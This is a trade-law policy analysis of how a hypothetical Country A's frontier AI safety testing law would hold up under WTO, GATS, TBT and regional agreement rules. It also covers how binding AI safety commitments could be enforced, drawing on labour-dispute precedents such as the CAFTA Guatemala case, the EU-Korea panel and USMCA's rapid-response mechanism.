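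A panel would first ask whether the models are "like" each other, which depends mainly on whether they compete. A could argue that a frontier model and a small one are different services. That is probably true for hard research problems, but many customers only want their email summarised and would accept either. A would find it harder to distinguish its own exempt frontier model from C's.

The panel would then ask whether the law worsens the competitive position of C's companies. Under GATS, even formally identical treatment can fail this test. In a 2016 case about Argentine financial rules, the Appellate Body confirmed that a government's reasons for the difference don't count at this stage and are considered under the exceptions instead.

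Under the TBT Agreement, panels consider a country's reasons earlier in the analysis, as in US–Tuna II. Mexico challenged American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. The rules were strict about the fishing method Mexico's fleet used and much looser about dangers to dolphins in other oceans. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that this difference was not even-handed. The United States extended and adjusted its requirements, and in 2018 it won because the rules now matched the level of risk in each fishery.

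By that standard, A can defend the computation threshold fairly well. Training computation is an imperfect measure of a model's capability, but the two are related, and the threshold treats A's frontier developer the same as C's. The revenue threshold is much harder to defend, because a bioweapons recipe is just as dangerous when it comes from a company with low sales. A's best argument for it is that small companies can't afford the compliance costs. That might justify a shorter report, but it hardly justifies skipping a safety test.

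Revenue thresholds have already caused one trade dispute. France's digital services tax applied to companies with worldwide digital revenue of at least €750 million, and in 2019 the US Trade Representative concluded that it discriminated against American companies. That finding was made under American law, and no WTO panel ruled on it, but it led the US to threaten tariffs on French goods. A should expect the same complaint about a $500 million threshold.

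The draft's evaluation, publication and incident clauses don't mention revenue, and A should keep revenue out of them. If A wants to reduce the burden on small companies, it can give them a longer deadline for the full report or pay for their tests.

### The general exceptions

Even if a panel finds discrimination or a broken market-access promise, A can still win under an exception. For services, GATS Article XIV contains the general exceptions, including those for public order and for life and health, and USMCA uses them in its digital chapter. GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, has a similar list. The TBT Agreement has no separate list because panels already consider a rule's purpose when deciding whether it breaks the agreement.

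To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. A measure that passes must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph, the chapeau, and governments often fail at this step. The chapeau rules out arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade.

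Under US–Gambling, the complaining country has to name an alternative measure, and the defending government then has to show that it isn't reasonably available or wouldn't achieve the same protection. The defender doesn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative. Antigua suggested negotiations, but the Appellate Body said that talks with an uncertain outcome were not an alternative. It accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost under the chapeau, because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied to American companies as well as foreign ones.

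In EC–Asbestos (2001), Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, arguing that "controlled use", with safety precautions for workers, would be enough. The Appellate Body upheld the ban. It said that each government may choose its own level of protection. France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease, and controlled use could not guarantee that. The Appellate Body also said that a government doesn't need to quantify the risk, and may rely in good faith on respected scientists who hold a minority view.

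EC–Seal Products (2014) was about an EU ban on seal products, adopted because Europeans objected to cruel hunting. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But the EU exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts, and nearly all the benefit went to Greenland. The EU had not made comparable efforts to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption, so the ban failed the chapeau.

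### Testing before release when the harm is uncertain

A WTO panel would probably accept that protecting people from biological weapons or cyberattacks on hospitals is an aim of the highest importance. But nobody can show how likely a given model is to cause such harm. The dangers of asbestos were well established by 2001, whereas experts still disagree about many of the dangers of AI.

That makes A's case harder than France's but probably not hopeless, since France did not have to quantify its risk either. A would need a risk assessment, preferably one it wrote before passing the law, with results from actual models and the views of named scientists, because a minister's statement of concern would not be enough.

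A would also have to show that testing helps. The WTO describes a dispute over a government programme that was arguably meant to narrow the digital divide. The adjudicators accepted that aim as reasonably important but rejected the defence because nobody had shown that the offending parts of the programme were necessary to achieve it. So A should keep records of what its institute finds, especially flaws that developers' own tests missed.

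C's most obvious alternative is self-assessment, in which developers test their own models and publish the results. This would be cheaper and cause no delay. But if the developer and A's institute each missed 40 per cent of dangerous flaws, and did so independently, together they would miss only 16 per cent. Self-assessment alone would therefore miss two and a half times as many. The institute's tests would add less if both tended to miss the same flaws, but the institute also has no product to sell and may have classified information.

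C could propose other alternatives too, and some are harder to answer.

| C's alternative | A's best reply | Who has the better argument |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | It misses more flaws, and the developer has a reason to pass its own model | A |
| Testing after release | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded | A for open weights; less clear for an online service, which a developer can switch off |
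| Certification to an international management standard | It checks how the company is run, not what the model can do | A |
| A test by a competent private or foreign evaluator | Some tests need classified information | C, except for the classified tests |

The management standard would probably be ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has called the world's first for AI management systems. Under the TBT Agreement, C would have to prove that the standard is an effective and appropriate way to achieve A's aim, which C would struggle to do where that aim concerns biological weapons.

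A could not answer by presenting testing guidance from the ten-member network of AI institutes as an international standard. In US–Tuna II, the Appellate Body found that rules from a dolphin conservation agreement were not an international standard because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. If the institutes want their methods to count as international standards under WTO law, they should take them to a body open to every WTO member, such as ISO.

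The last row of the table should worry A most. If a qualified laboratory in C could run the same test, A would have trouble explaining why its own institute must do it. The evaluation clause lets each country designate "an independent body", so A's law should allow such laboratories to be designated too.

A also has to meet its own standard of protection. Under the draft, a developer can release its model once the testing period ends, even if the institute was too understaffed to begin its review. C would say that a country which allows this can't claim to accept no untested models. C could also point out that the EU and the American states protect their people without compulsory public testing of every frontier model. This second objection is weaker, because under EC–Asbestos, A may choose a higher level of protection than others do. The best remedy for the first is to give the institute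 enough staff.

Under the TBT Agreement, a government may ask only for the information it needs to assess whether a product complies, and it must protect legitimate commercial interests. The draft's rule that evaluators work on the developer's machines and copy nothing should satisfy this. A can defend retraining the model as necessary because prompts alone may not reveal what the model can do but refuses to.

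### The security exception

A government that fears biological weapons may prefer to defend its AI safety rules on national security grounds. Both GATT and GATS let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and for decades some governments took this to mean that no panel could review such action.

The panel in Russia–Traffic in Transit (2019) rejected that view. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and refused to justify this in any detail. The panel noted that the words "which it considers necessary" come with a list of situations, and said a panel can check for itself whether one of them exists. Russia relied on "war or other emergency in international relations", which the panel defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general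 instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough. If an emergency exists, the government decides what its security requires, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must have some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won easily, given its relations with Ukraine since 2014.

A probably could not use this exception for routine testing. The risk that a chatbot might help a terrorist is serious, but it is a permanent feature of the technology and doesn't arise from a crisis with another state. Invoking an international emergency against a developer from a friendly country would be especially odd. The exception fits better if A bans models from a country that is threatening to attack it, or keeps weights from going there. GATS also has a separate branch for services that supply the military.

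USMCA's security exception has no such list of situations, so a measure could qualify for it and still fail at the WTO. The United States still maintains that the WTO exception is entirely self-judging, and in 2022 it rejected panel rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Because the WTO's appeals system is not functioning, a government that takes this position can keep a ruling from becoming binding.

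Governments invoke security long before a dispute begins. India once argued that its telecommunications rules fell outside the TBT Agreement because their aim was national security. The United States replied that the agreement covered the rules because it lists national security as a legitimate aim. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, finds that security has nevertheless become an informal "quasi-exception" in WTO committees, because governments that invoke it hardly engage with the complaint.

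### Accepting B's tests and refusing C's

Mutual recognition is selective by design, and A will want to recognise B's institute before it has assessed C's. A may do this if it judges every institute by the same criteria and gives C a fair chance to meet them.

The closest case is one China won against the United States in 2010 over poultry imports. A 2009 American law had stopped the agriculture department from spending money on considering imports of Chinese poultry, while other countries' applications went ahead. The United States could have examined China's inspection system and found it inadequate, but it could not refuse to examine it.

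GATS Article VII applies the same idea to services. A member that recognises another country's licences or certificates must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable arrangement, and must not use recognition to discriminate. The article may not apply here, because it refers to standards for "services suppliers" and A's institute tests models, not the companies that sell them. If it doesn't apply, A loses its express permission to recognise B alone and has to defend itself under the ordinary most-favoured-nation rule. A could reduce this risk by licensing the developer, with a passed test as one condition of the licence.

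For goods, the TBT Agreement requires members to accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give assurance equivalent to their own. Members may first insist on talks about the foreign testers' technical competence. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate agreements recognizing each other's test results, and requires at least one party to notify the WTO of any such agreement that may significantly affect trade.

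**Regional agreements.** Putting recognition into a trade agreement with B probably doesn't solve A's problem, even though WTO law lets countries in a free trade area treat each other better than outsiders. To qualify for this exception in services, the agreement must have substantial sectoral coverage and remove substantially all discrimination between the parties in the sectors it covers. A stand-alone digital agreement would have difficulty meeting these conditions, but one that amends a full free trade agreement has a better chance.

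Even then, A would have to connect the better treatment to the trade agreement. In 1999, Turkey defended its import quotas on Indian textiles as part of its customs union with the EU, but the Appellate Body rejected the defence because the union could have been formed without them. A could hardly claim that free trade with B depends on refusing to read test reports from C. The exception for goods also provides only that GATT itself does not prevent free trade areas, so it may not excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement.

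Governments sign closed recognition agreements anyway and seldom face a challenge, partly because the governments left out have closed agreements of their own. An open clause would still be safer, and A would have to do little more than assess applicants.

> *Illustration.* A Party that accepts test reports from a body in the other Party shall publish the criteria that the body met. A body in any other country may apply for the same treatment. The regulator shall decide within 12 months, based on those criteria alone, and shall give written reasons for a refusal.

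The criteria can be demanding. They might require a testing body to be independent of the developer, to publish its methods and to let A's staff watch its tests. If C's only institute belongs to the ministry that funds C's leading developer, A has a good reason to refuse the institute's reports and doesn't need to name C.

### AI in the TBT Committee

Most disagreements about regulations do not reach a panel. Members discuss them in the TBT Committee, where any government can raise a "specific trade concern" about another's measure, usually while still a draft. Lachmann reports that by late 2025 members had notified more than 61,000 measures to the committee and raised 886 concerns, while only 11 disputes had led to findings under the agreement.

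eTrade for all reports that 80 specific trade concerns at the WTO have focused on AI, but most of these seem to be about hardware. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) finds more than 71 concerns about AI-related goods, such as chips, wafers and gallium, of which 38 were in the TBT Committee. It counts only six concerns about the digital economy in the services council, where most disputes over online models would belong, and describes TBT notifications that explicitly address AI as "still limited".

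Lachmann counts differently, including only measures that deal with the intangible side of digital products, and finds 47 concerns in the TBT Committee up to the summer of 2025, 25 of them since 2020. China, the EU and the United States took part in all but one. China had to answer 19 and the EU 16, while smaller developing countries have hardly been involved.

The most relevant concern is the one China raised about the EU's AI Act. The EU notified its proposal in 2021, and the committee discussed it from March 2022 to June 2023. China began with eight points. It said the definition of an AI system was too broad, and the discussions also covered regulators' possible access to source code. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's. China later stopped asking for a new definition, but the final one remained broad, and Lachmann sees little sign that the exchange influenced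 the law. No developing country submitted an AI-specific notification until April 2024, when Kenya notified a code of practice.

Some other concerns have remained unresolved for much longer. By November 2025, members had raised China's cybersecurity law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times, often by referring to their statements at the previous meeting.

A should still notify its draft law. The EU treated its AI Act as something the committee could discuss, and Lachmann finds that governments have recently stopped arguing that software falls outside the TBT Agreement. Notifying the draft wouldn't concede that the agreement covers it, since China once said it had notified a regulation only "to show good will". The committee recommends allowing 60 days for comments, and members normally leave six months between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it. A therefore needs at least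 eight months, plus time to revise the draft. It could also send the text to the services council, which would be unusual but would make it harder for C to claim surprise.

Azevedo (2025) examines how the TBT Agreement's rules on transparency and international standards could reduce the fragmentation of AI regulation. The committee's record suggests these rules will work better for technical details than for laws to which a government has a strong political commitment. C might persuade A to clarify how its institute protects confidential files, but it is unlikely to talk A out of testing.

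### The WTO e-commerce agreement and the moratorium

The WTO has a new text on digital trade, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, but its legal status is in dispute. About 90 members negotiated it and settled the main text in July 2024. It covers subjects including consumer protection, electronic payments, data protection and digital trade facilitation, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between participants. It has no article on AI. The negotiators also left out data flows, data location and source code, the three subjects on which the United States had withdrawn its proposals in 2023.

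The omissions mostly help A, because the agreement adds no new source-code ban that C could use to challenge a safety test. But the agreement also doesn't require any government to regulate AI, and it doesn't fix the stricter source-code articles in older treaties.

The participants wanted to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, but this requires the consent of all members, which they did not get. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade decided to go ahead on an interim basis, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* reports that six countries, including Chile, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, did not endorse this step.

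Other WTO members have since questioned the agreement's status. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long argument in July over whether the group, which by then had 67 members, may use the WTO's staff and director-general to run the agreement. Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance, and the United States said this was not a WTO agreement. On 24 September, the group circulated written answers to India's questions.

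Members at the same conference failed to renew the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which had been in place since 1998. The two sides blame each other. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to an extension until the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) gives a different but compatible account, saying that Brazil would accept about two years and that Washington refused a short extension. A later meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the moratorium as "currently lapsed".

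The lapse does not directly affect the three duties, because a safety test is not a customs duty. However, WTO members may now try to tax downloads, possibly including model weights, unless another agreement stops them. The CPTPP and many other digital trade agreements still ban customs duties on downloads between their members. If A put a tariff on models from countries without a safety law, the tariff would conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule.

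A is better off asking B for a binding duty to test frontier models than seeking one at the WTO. The duty would need the consent of all 166 member governments to become part of WTO law, and those same governments could not agree to extend a 28-year-old promise not to tax downloads, even though most of them supported it.

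## Making the commitment enforceable

If Country B signs the clauses and then ignores them, Country A can start a dispute and, if it wins, take back something it gave B in the treaty. It can't send in inspectors or fine B's developer. Governments have used similar procedures to hold each other to promises about workers' rights, and the results of those disputes are the closest evidence on how an AI safety duty would fare.

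### From complaint to penalty

The European Union's digital trade agreement with Korea is a typical example. Article 32 sends disputes to the procedure in their 2010 free trade agreement. *Adjudicating Sustainability Standards under FTAs* (Sabitha, 2024) describes that procedure as largely resembling the WTO's.

1. The complaining government asks for consultations.
2. If these fail, it can ask for a panel of arbitrators.
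3. The panel rules on whether the other government broke the agreement. A government that loses must take "any measure necessary to comply in good faith".
4. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can apply temporary remedies. In trade agreements this usually means suspending benefits, for example by putting a tariff back on the loser's goods.

The procedure has no appeal stage, which has turned out to be an advantage. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A government that loses before a WTO panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal. Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but this helps only in disputes between those members. A and B can avoid the problem by making their own panel's rulings final.

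Trade agreements usually limit retaliation to roughly the value of the trade that the winning country lost because of the breach. If B's regulator ignores a theft of model weights, A's exporters may lose nothing, so A could win the case and have no right to retaliate. The safety chapter should therefore set the size of its penalties in advance.

B can also leave the agreement. Either side can end the EU–Korea digital agreement with six months' notice, so no penalty under it can be worse than losing the agreement. That is a reason to put safety duties in a large trade agreement, where B would also lose its lower tariffs by leaving.

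Only governments can use the procedure. Article 40 gives private persons no rights under the agreement, and it bars each side from letting anyone sue the other in its domestic courts for breaking the agreement. If an untested model from B harmed people in A, the victims could not use the treaty to sue B's government. A company in A that follows the rules could not use it to sue over a rival in B that doesn't, either. The victims or the company would have to persuade A's government to bring a case, and that government might not want a dispute with B at the time.

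A powerful government can penalise a trading partner under its own law instead of using the treaty. USMCA commits its members to ban imports made with forced labour. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative found, in an investigation under American law, that Canada and Mexico had failed to enforce their bans, and imposed a 10 per cent tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026). Both countries contest the findings and the tariff. If A is much smaller than B, A can't do this and needs a panel more.

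### How much enforcement to ask for

A can ask for less than the full procedure, and may have to if B is nervous about penalties.

| Option | What A can do if B breaks a promise | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dispute settlement | Win a binding ruling, then suspend benefits | USMCA's labour chapter | B may insist on vaguer duties in return |
| Expert panel without sanctions | Obtain a public finding and recommendations | Labour and environment rules in EU trade agreements | B can ignore the findings |
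| Committee only | Raise the matter at a meeting | Most of the labour side agreement to NAFTA, USMCA's predecessor | B can refuse to agree that anything is wrong |

NAFTA's labour side agreement allowed full dispute settlement only over a persistent failure to enforce rules on workplace safety, child labour or minimum wages. Complaints about the right to form a union could lead only to cooperation and talks between ministers.

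Any of these options can include a promise not to weaken existing law, often called a non-regression clause. Under USMCA, governments may not waive or relax their labour laws in a way that affects trade or investment. A similar AI clause would stop B from exempting its developer from testing in order to attract a new data centre. The clause would have no effect until B passed a safety law.

The promise would bind A as well. If A's legislature later suspended its own safety law, as some members of the US Congress want to do to state laws, A would be in breach. The clause would need an exception for updates to the computation threshold, since raising the threshold would exempt some models from the law.

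### Guatemala: 74 workers and no breach

The United States and Guatemala belong to CAFTA-DR, a 2004 trade agreement with the Dominican Republic and several other Central American countries. Under its labour chapter, a government's failure to enforce its own labour laws is a breach only if it affects trade and is part of a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction". American and Guatemalan unions complained in April 2008, and a panel ruled in June 2017.

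The United States lost its labor case against Guatemala even though the panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017), a trade-law blog post, reproduces the key reasoning. The panel reasoned that the failures together might have amounted to a recurring course of inaction, but the United States had not shown that together they affected trade. The panel found that one failure had affected trade, but a single failure did not count as a recurring course of inaction.

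The panel's test for an effect on trade was less strict than this result suggests. The failure had to give some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade. According to the full ruling, on USTR's website, the United States did not have to calculate the advantage precisely, obtain the employers' records or show that Guatemala had intended it. The panel was willing to infer an advantage from the failure's likely consequences. The United States could not meet this test even with garment factories and other exporters, so A would have little hope of meeting it with a model that B's developer doesn't export.

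Three of the panel's other decisions matter to a drafter:

- It judged whether a breach existed on the day in 2011 when the United States asked for a panel. Later events could only show that a breach had continued.
- The United States had blacked out parts of its evidence. A majority of the panel decided that it had no authority to make the United States hand over the missing information, although one member thought this was unfair to Guatemala.
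- CAFTA-DR excuses a government whose inaction reflects a reasonable use of discretion or a bona fide decision about resources. The panel held that the accused government has to prove this, because foreigners rarely know how it made the decision.

USMCA's negotiators kept the requirement that a failure to enforce labour law affect trade or investment, but they reversed the burden of proof. A panel now presumes this effect unless the accused government shows otherwise. The negotiators also made it harder for a government to block a panel from forming.

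### Korea: a non-binding report and three conventions

The EU's 2010 agreement with Korea took a different approach. Its labour chapter has its own procedure, in which experts make recommendations and the two sides promise only their "best efforts" to accommodate them. The EU complained that Korean law kept self-employed and dismissed workers out of trade unions, and that Korea had not tried hard enough to ratify four fundamental conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards.

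Korea answered that the EU had not shown any effect on trade. The EU didn't try to, and in January 2021 the experts decided that it didn't have to. The chapter covered trade-related aspects of labour "except as otherwise provided", and the experts read the article on fundamental rights as one of the exceptions. Sabitha finds this reasoning weak and worries that it turns a trade agreement into a means of enforcing ILO commitments, which would confirm developing countries' suspicions of labour clauses. A digital trade agreement can avoid this argument by stating that its safety duties apply whether or not a breach affects trade.

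The experts found that parts of Korea's union law broke the agreement, but that Korea had kept its promise of "continued and sustained efforts" on the conventions. They read that promise as a best-endeavour duty that requires more than minimal steps but less than every available measure, and Korea's efforts since 2017 had been slow but real. By this standard, a government would breach a "shall endeavour" clause by doing nothing, but not by making slow progress.

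Korea then did much of what the EU wanted. Its parliament approved three of the four conventions, as Agence Europe's *Seoul ratifies three fundamental conventions of International Labour Organization* reports, and Korea ratified them in April 2021. Parliament left out the convention on abolishing forced labour, which would conflict with Korean law on prison labour. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute*, a law journal article, describes the ratifications and changes to the union law as results of the case. But the work is not complete, and civil society groups from both sides were still assessing how far Korea had followed the recommendations in September 2025, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *11th meeting of the EU-Korea Civil Society Forum* (2025).

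Korea ratified the conventions after the ruling, even though it had won on that point and the procedure could not have penalised it. This is encouraging for A if B won't accept sanctions. But Korea had been moving towards ratification for years before the ruling, so the case may have sped up a reform that was already coming.

### Penalties for a single factory

USMCA's rapid-response labour mechanism lets the United States act against one Mexican workplace instead of the whole country. It covers workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively in factories, mines and services that trade across the border or compete with traded products. It doesn't cover farms. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) sets out the mechanism's deadlines.

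Anyone can send a petition to the American government, which has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the United States asks Mexico for a review, and Mexico has 45 days to investigate and try to fix the problem. The two governments then have 10 days to agree on a remedy. If they can't, a panel of labour experts can examine the case. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can end the lower tariffs on the factory's goods or impose penalties on them, and can block the goods of repeat offenders.

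The pressure starts well before any ruling. When the United States opened a case against a maker of car textiles in October 2026, it also suspended the final assessment of duties on the factory's goods, according to IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026). The goods could still enter the country, but importers could not be sure how much duty they would owe.

The mechanism had produced 52 cases by 12 November 2026, according to Mexican labour ministry figures in La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026). Mexico had finished 49 investigations, found no sign of a violation in 14 of them, and counted 33 cases as closed. In August, the Congressional Research Service put the number of American cases at about 40. The Mexican total is more recent and appears to include complaints from Canada, which has a separate mechanism with Mexico.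 Cases have become more frequent, with 20 between January 2025 and 28 October 2026, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026).

The US Trade Representative estimated that by January 2025 the mechanism had helped 42,000 people through back pay, reinstatement or free union elections. That is less than 1 per cent of Mexico's more than 5 million manufacturing workers. Dismissed workers got their jobs back in nearly two-thirds of the 32 cases concluded by mid-2025, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025). Brookings counts 11 cases in which workers gained a new union, a new or revised collective agreement, or both.

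The results have weakened over time. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that wants a stronger mechanism, finds that most cases opened since 2023 have produced neither a new union nor a new agreement. It also finds that some common remedies, such as a company statement of neutrality towards unions, did not bring lasting change. Governments still use these remedies. A neutrality statement was among the steps that settled a case at a car-parts factory in August 2026, according to USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026).

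Few cases reach a panel, and those that do are slow. The Congressional Research Service counted six by August 2026. The United States lost the first ruling, over a Grupo México mine, in May 2024 and won the next, over a call centre, in August 2025. USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds Denial of Rights by Atento* (2025) calls this win the first successful labour case under any trade agreement, which is true only if the EU's partial win against Korea doesn't count. A second win, over the Camino Rojo mine, came in March 2026, about 18 months after the United States asked Mexico for a review. In September 2026, unions from all three countries used Maquila Solidarity Network's *Improved protections for labour rights must be included in the trade negotiations* to complain of flawed investigations and excessive delays by panels.

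The mechanism is also lopsided. The United States accepts complaints about an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order from the country's labour board, and Mexico has never filed one. B would probably reject terms like these, and A doesn't need them if both countries have frontier developers.

### Would they have reformed anyway?

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the treaty. Some of the dismissed workers might have won their jobs back in Mexico's new labour courts, and unions may choose factories where they already expect to win.

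The same doubt applies to national laws. Mexico began its main labour reforms with a constitutional change, and in 2019 passed a law giving workers a secret vote on their unions and contracts, before USMCA entered into force in 2020. Brookings traces the reforms partly to American pressure during the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership talks, but also to a 2009 union complaint to the ILO and decades of campaigning inside Mexico. A president who expected the trade talks to raise the issue had already made reform part of his own programme.

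Simply comparing countries that accepted a clause with countries that refused it would exaggerate the clause's effect. Suppose ten countries accept an AI safety clause and ten refuse. Five years later, eight of the first group and three of the second have safety laws. The clause seems to have raised the share by 50 percentage points. But if six of the eight had a bill close to passing before they signed, and would have passed it anyway, the clause can account for only two laws, or 20 points. A careful study would compare countries that had made similar progress before signing, but so few countries have frontier developers that nobody could do this reliably for AI. Khorana and Mahate's index doesn't help either, because it doesn't cover what governments did after signing.

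In Mexico, the largest legal changes came while the United States could still refuse to conclude the deal. A could keep similar leverage by requiring B to pass its safety law before the agreement takes effect, instead of within two years afterwards.

### Where the comparison with labour holds

Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because there are so few developers. The rapid-response mechanism covers thousands of workplaces and will never reach most of them. A's regulator could keep a file on every frontier developer in B, and there might be only one. It could also check some of the duties from public sources, by reading B's statutes to see whether the law exists and looking at a developer's website to see whether it has published a framework.

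Other breaches are much harder to detect. A Mexican worker fired for joining a union knows it, has a reason to complain and may have a union to help. American officials received 56 petitions in the mechanism's first five years. But when a thief copies a model's weights, the only people who know may be the thief and a few of the developer's security staff, who have good reasons to keep quiet. A poor safety test can also look much like a good one to anyone without access to the model and the logs.

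A therefore needs its own source of complaints. The treaty could let employees and outside researchers send evidence to either government in confidence, and require both countries to protect them from dismissal. A would also need to fund monitoring, as the United States did with Mexico. The US Congress provided $30 million over eight years for monitoring, including labour attachés in Mexico, and another $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out its reforms. Monitoring one or two AI developers should cost far less, though A would need staff with the technical skills to read server logs.

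Panels in the labour cases could also rely on an outside standard. According to *Enforceable social clauses in trade agreements with bite*, when faced with the objection that freedom of association was too vague, the experts in the Korean case turned to ILO standards and decades of interpretation by the ILO's supervisory bodies. Environmental clauses can likewise refer to treaties with more than 190 signatories. Khorana and Mahate point out that AI has no comparable global declaration or binding framework. A panel deciding whether B had tested a model properly would have little to rely on except the text of the agreement, which is why the draft clauses and their annexes have to be so specific.

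**Penalties.** Suppose A puts a 5 per cent tariff back on $400 million of car parts from B. B's exporters would face up to $20 million a year in extra costs, while its AI developer would pay nothing. The sanction may still work if angry exporters lobby B's government to comply, but the government might care more about its only frontier developer than about car parts.

A penalty on the developer would be fairer. While B was in breach, A could refuse B's test reports and withhold the treaty's source-code and data-location protections from the developer, as long as A kept its WTO commitments. This works best on a developer that sells in A, but A can already apply its own law to that developer. A developer that sells only in B has little to lose, unless it depends on A for something else, such as computing capacity.

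### A law that nobody enforces

Suppose B passes the incident-reporting law on time, then gives its regulator three staff and no technical experts. In 2029 a former employee of B's developer tells a newspaper that someone copied a model's weights the year before and that the company didn't report it. The regulator doesn't investigate, and the company offers the model only in B.

If the treaty copied the wording from the Guatemala case, A would almost certainly lose. One ignored theft is not a sustained or recurring course of inaction. A would also have to show that the failure gave the developer a competitive advantage in trade. The developer doesn't export the model, and skipping a report that takes an afternoon to write saves it almost nothing. Hiding the theft may have helped it keep some customers, but they are all in B.

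The case would fail even with USMCA's presumption. B would have to prove that trade was unaffected, which would be easy if the developer had no foreign customers and no foreign rivals in B. The failure would also still have to be sustained or recurring.

B would next argue that its regulator had more urgent work. Under the approach in the Guatemala case, B would have to show that it had decided in good faith to put that work first. It might succeed if it produced a budget and a list of priorities, since many governments are short of inspectors. A would do better to have the treaty require a minimum capacity, such as a technical team able to open an investigation within a week.

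Proving the theft would be even harder. A has a newspaper story and one witness, while the developer has the server logs. If the panel had no more power over evidence than the one in the Guatemala case, B could leave the logs out of its submission. The clause should let the panel send an expert to the developer's premises to read the logs, and let it draw conclusions if B refuses.

> *Illustration.* Each Party shall effectively enforce the laws required by this Chapter. A single failure to investigate credible evidence of an unreported incident is a breach, even if it does not affect trade. On request, a Party shall investigate within 30 days and send its findings to the other Party. If the Parties disagree, a panel that includes a technical expert shall rule within 60 days. The panel may examine the developer's logs on its premises, and may draw adverse conclusions if a Party prevents this.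 A Party that does not comply within 30 days of the ruling shall add the sum in Annex 4 to its regulator's budget every year until it complies. If it does not pay, the other Party may suspend tariff benefits of equal value.

With these deadlines, A would have a ruling about three months after its request, plus the time needed to appoint the panel. The two governments should therefore agree on a list of panellists when they sign. The payment suits this case because B's regulator is short of money, and car-part exporters would suffer only if B refused to pay. B would still have to find people who understand server logs, and A may need to lend B some of its own experts.

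## Getting a partner to agree

Country A still needs Country B to sign its draft. None of the governments discussed below has publicly asked for a binding AI safety duty in a trade agreement. The most detailed AI proposals in current trade talks come from American industry, and they would mostly limit what governments may ask of developers.

### What the United States asks for

The United States adopted the source-code ban in the Trans-Pacific Partnership and extended it to algorithms in USMCA. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for such rules at the WTO, saying it wanted to give Congress room to debate how to regulate large technology companies. The withdrawal changed no existing treaty, and the second Trump administration has since put the ban back into its own agreements.

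In an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, the partner accepts a long list of American demands, and the United States sets a revised tariff on the partner's goods. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counts ten of these agreements by August 2026, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA is a Washington trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All ten partners promise not to discriminate against American digital services.

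The US trade agreement with Malaysia could restrict safety testing. Article 3.4 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) bars Malaysia from making Americans transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there. Model weights are surely proprietary knowledge, so the ban would cover them even if they are not source code.

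The exception for "specific" investigations is nearly identical to USMCA's and covers only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the article would let Malaysia demand an American developer's code after an accident, but not access to its model weights. It would still allow prompting a model, but not the deeper parts of A's test. The negotiators may not have intended this, since they seem to have widened the ban but copied an older exception.

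If B has signed an agreement like Malaysia's, three other provisions would affect its talks with A:

- B must consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If B makes a free trade or preferential economic agreement that does so, and consultations fail, the United States may end its own agreement with B and put the tariff back. The text does not define these interests.
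- B must admit American goods that meet American rules without further conformity assessment. This would cover a toy with a built-in model but not an online chatbot.
- If the United States thinks B has broken the agreement, it can act under American law without first winning before a panel.

B could therefore lose its tariff rate over a law that applied mainly to American developers, even if the law was fair. B may refuse A's clause for that reason alone.

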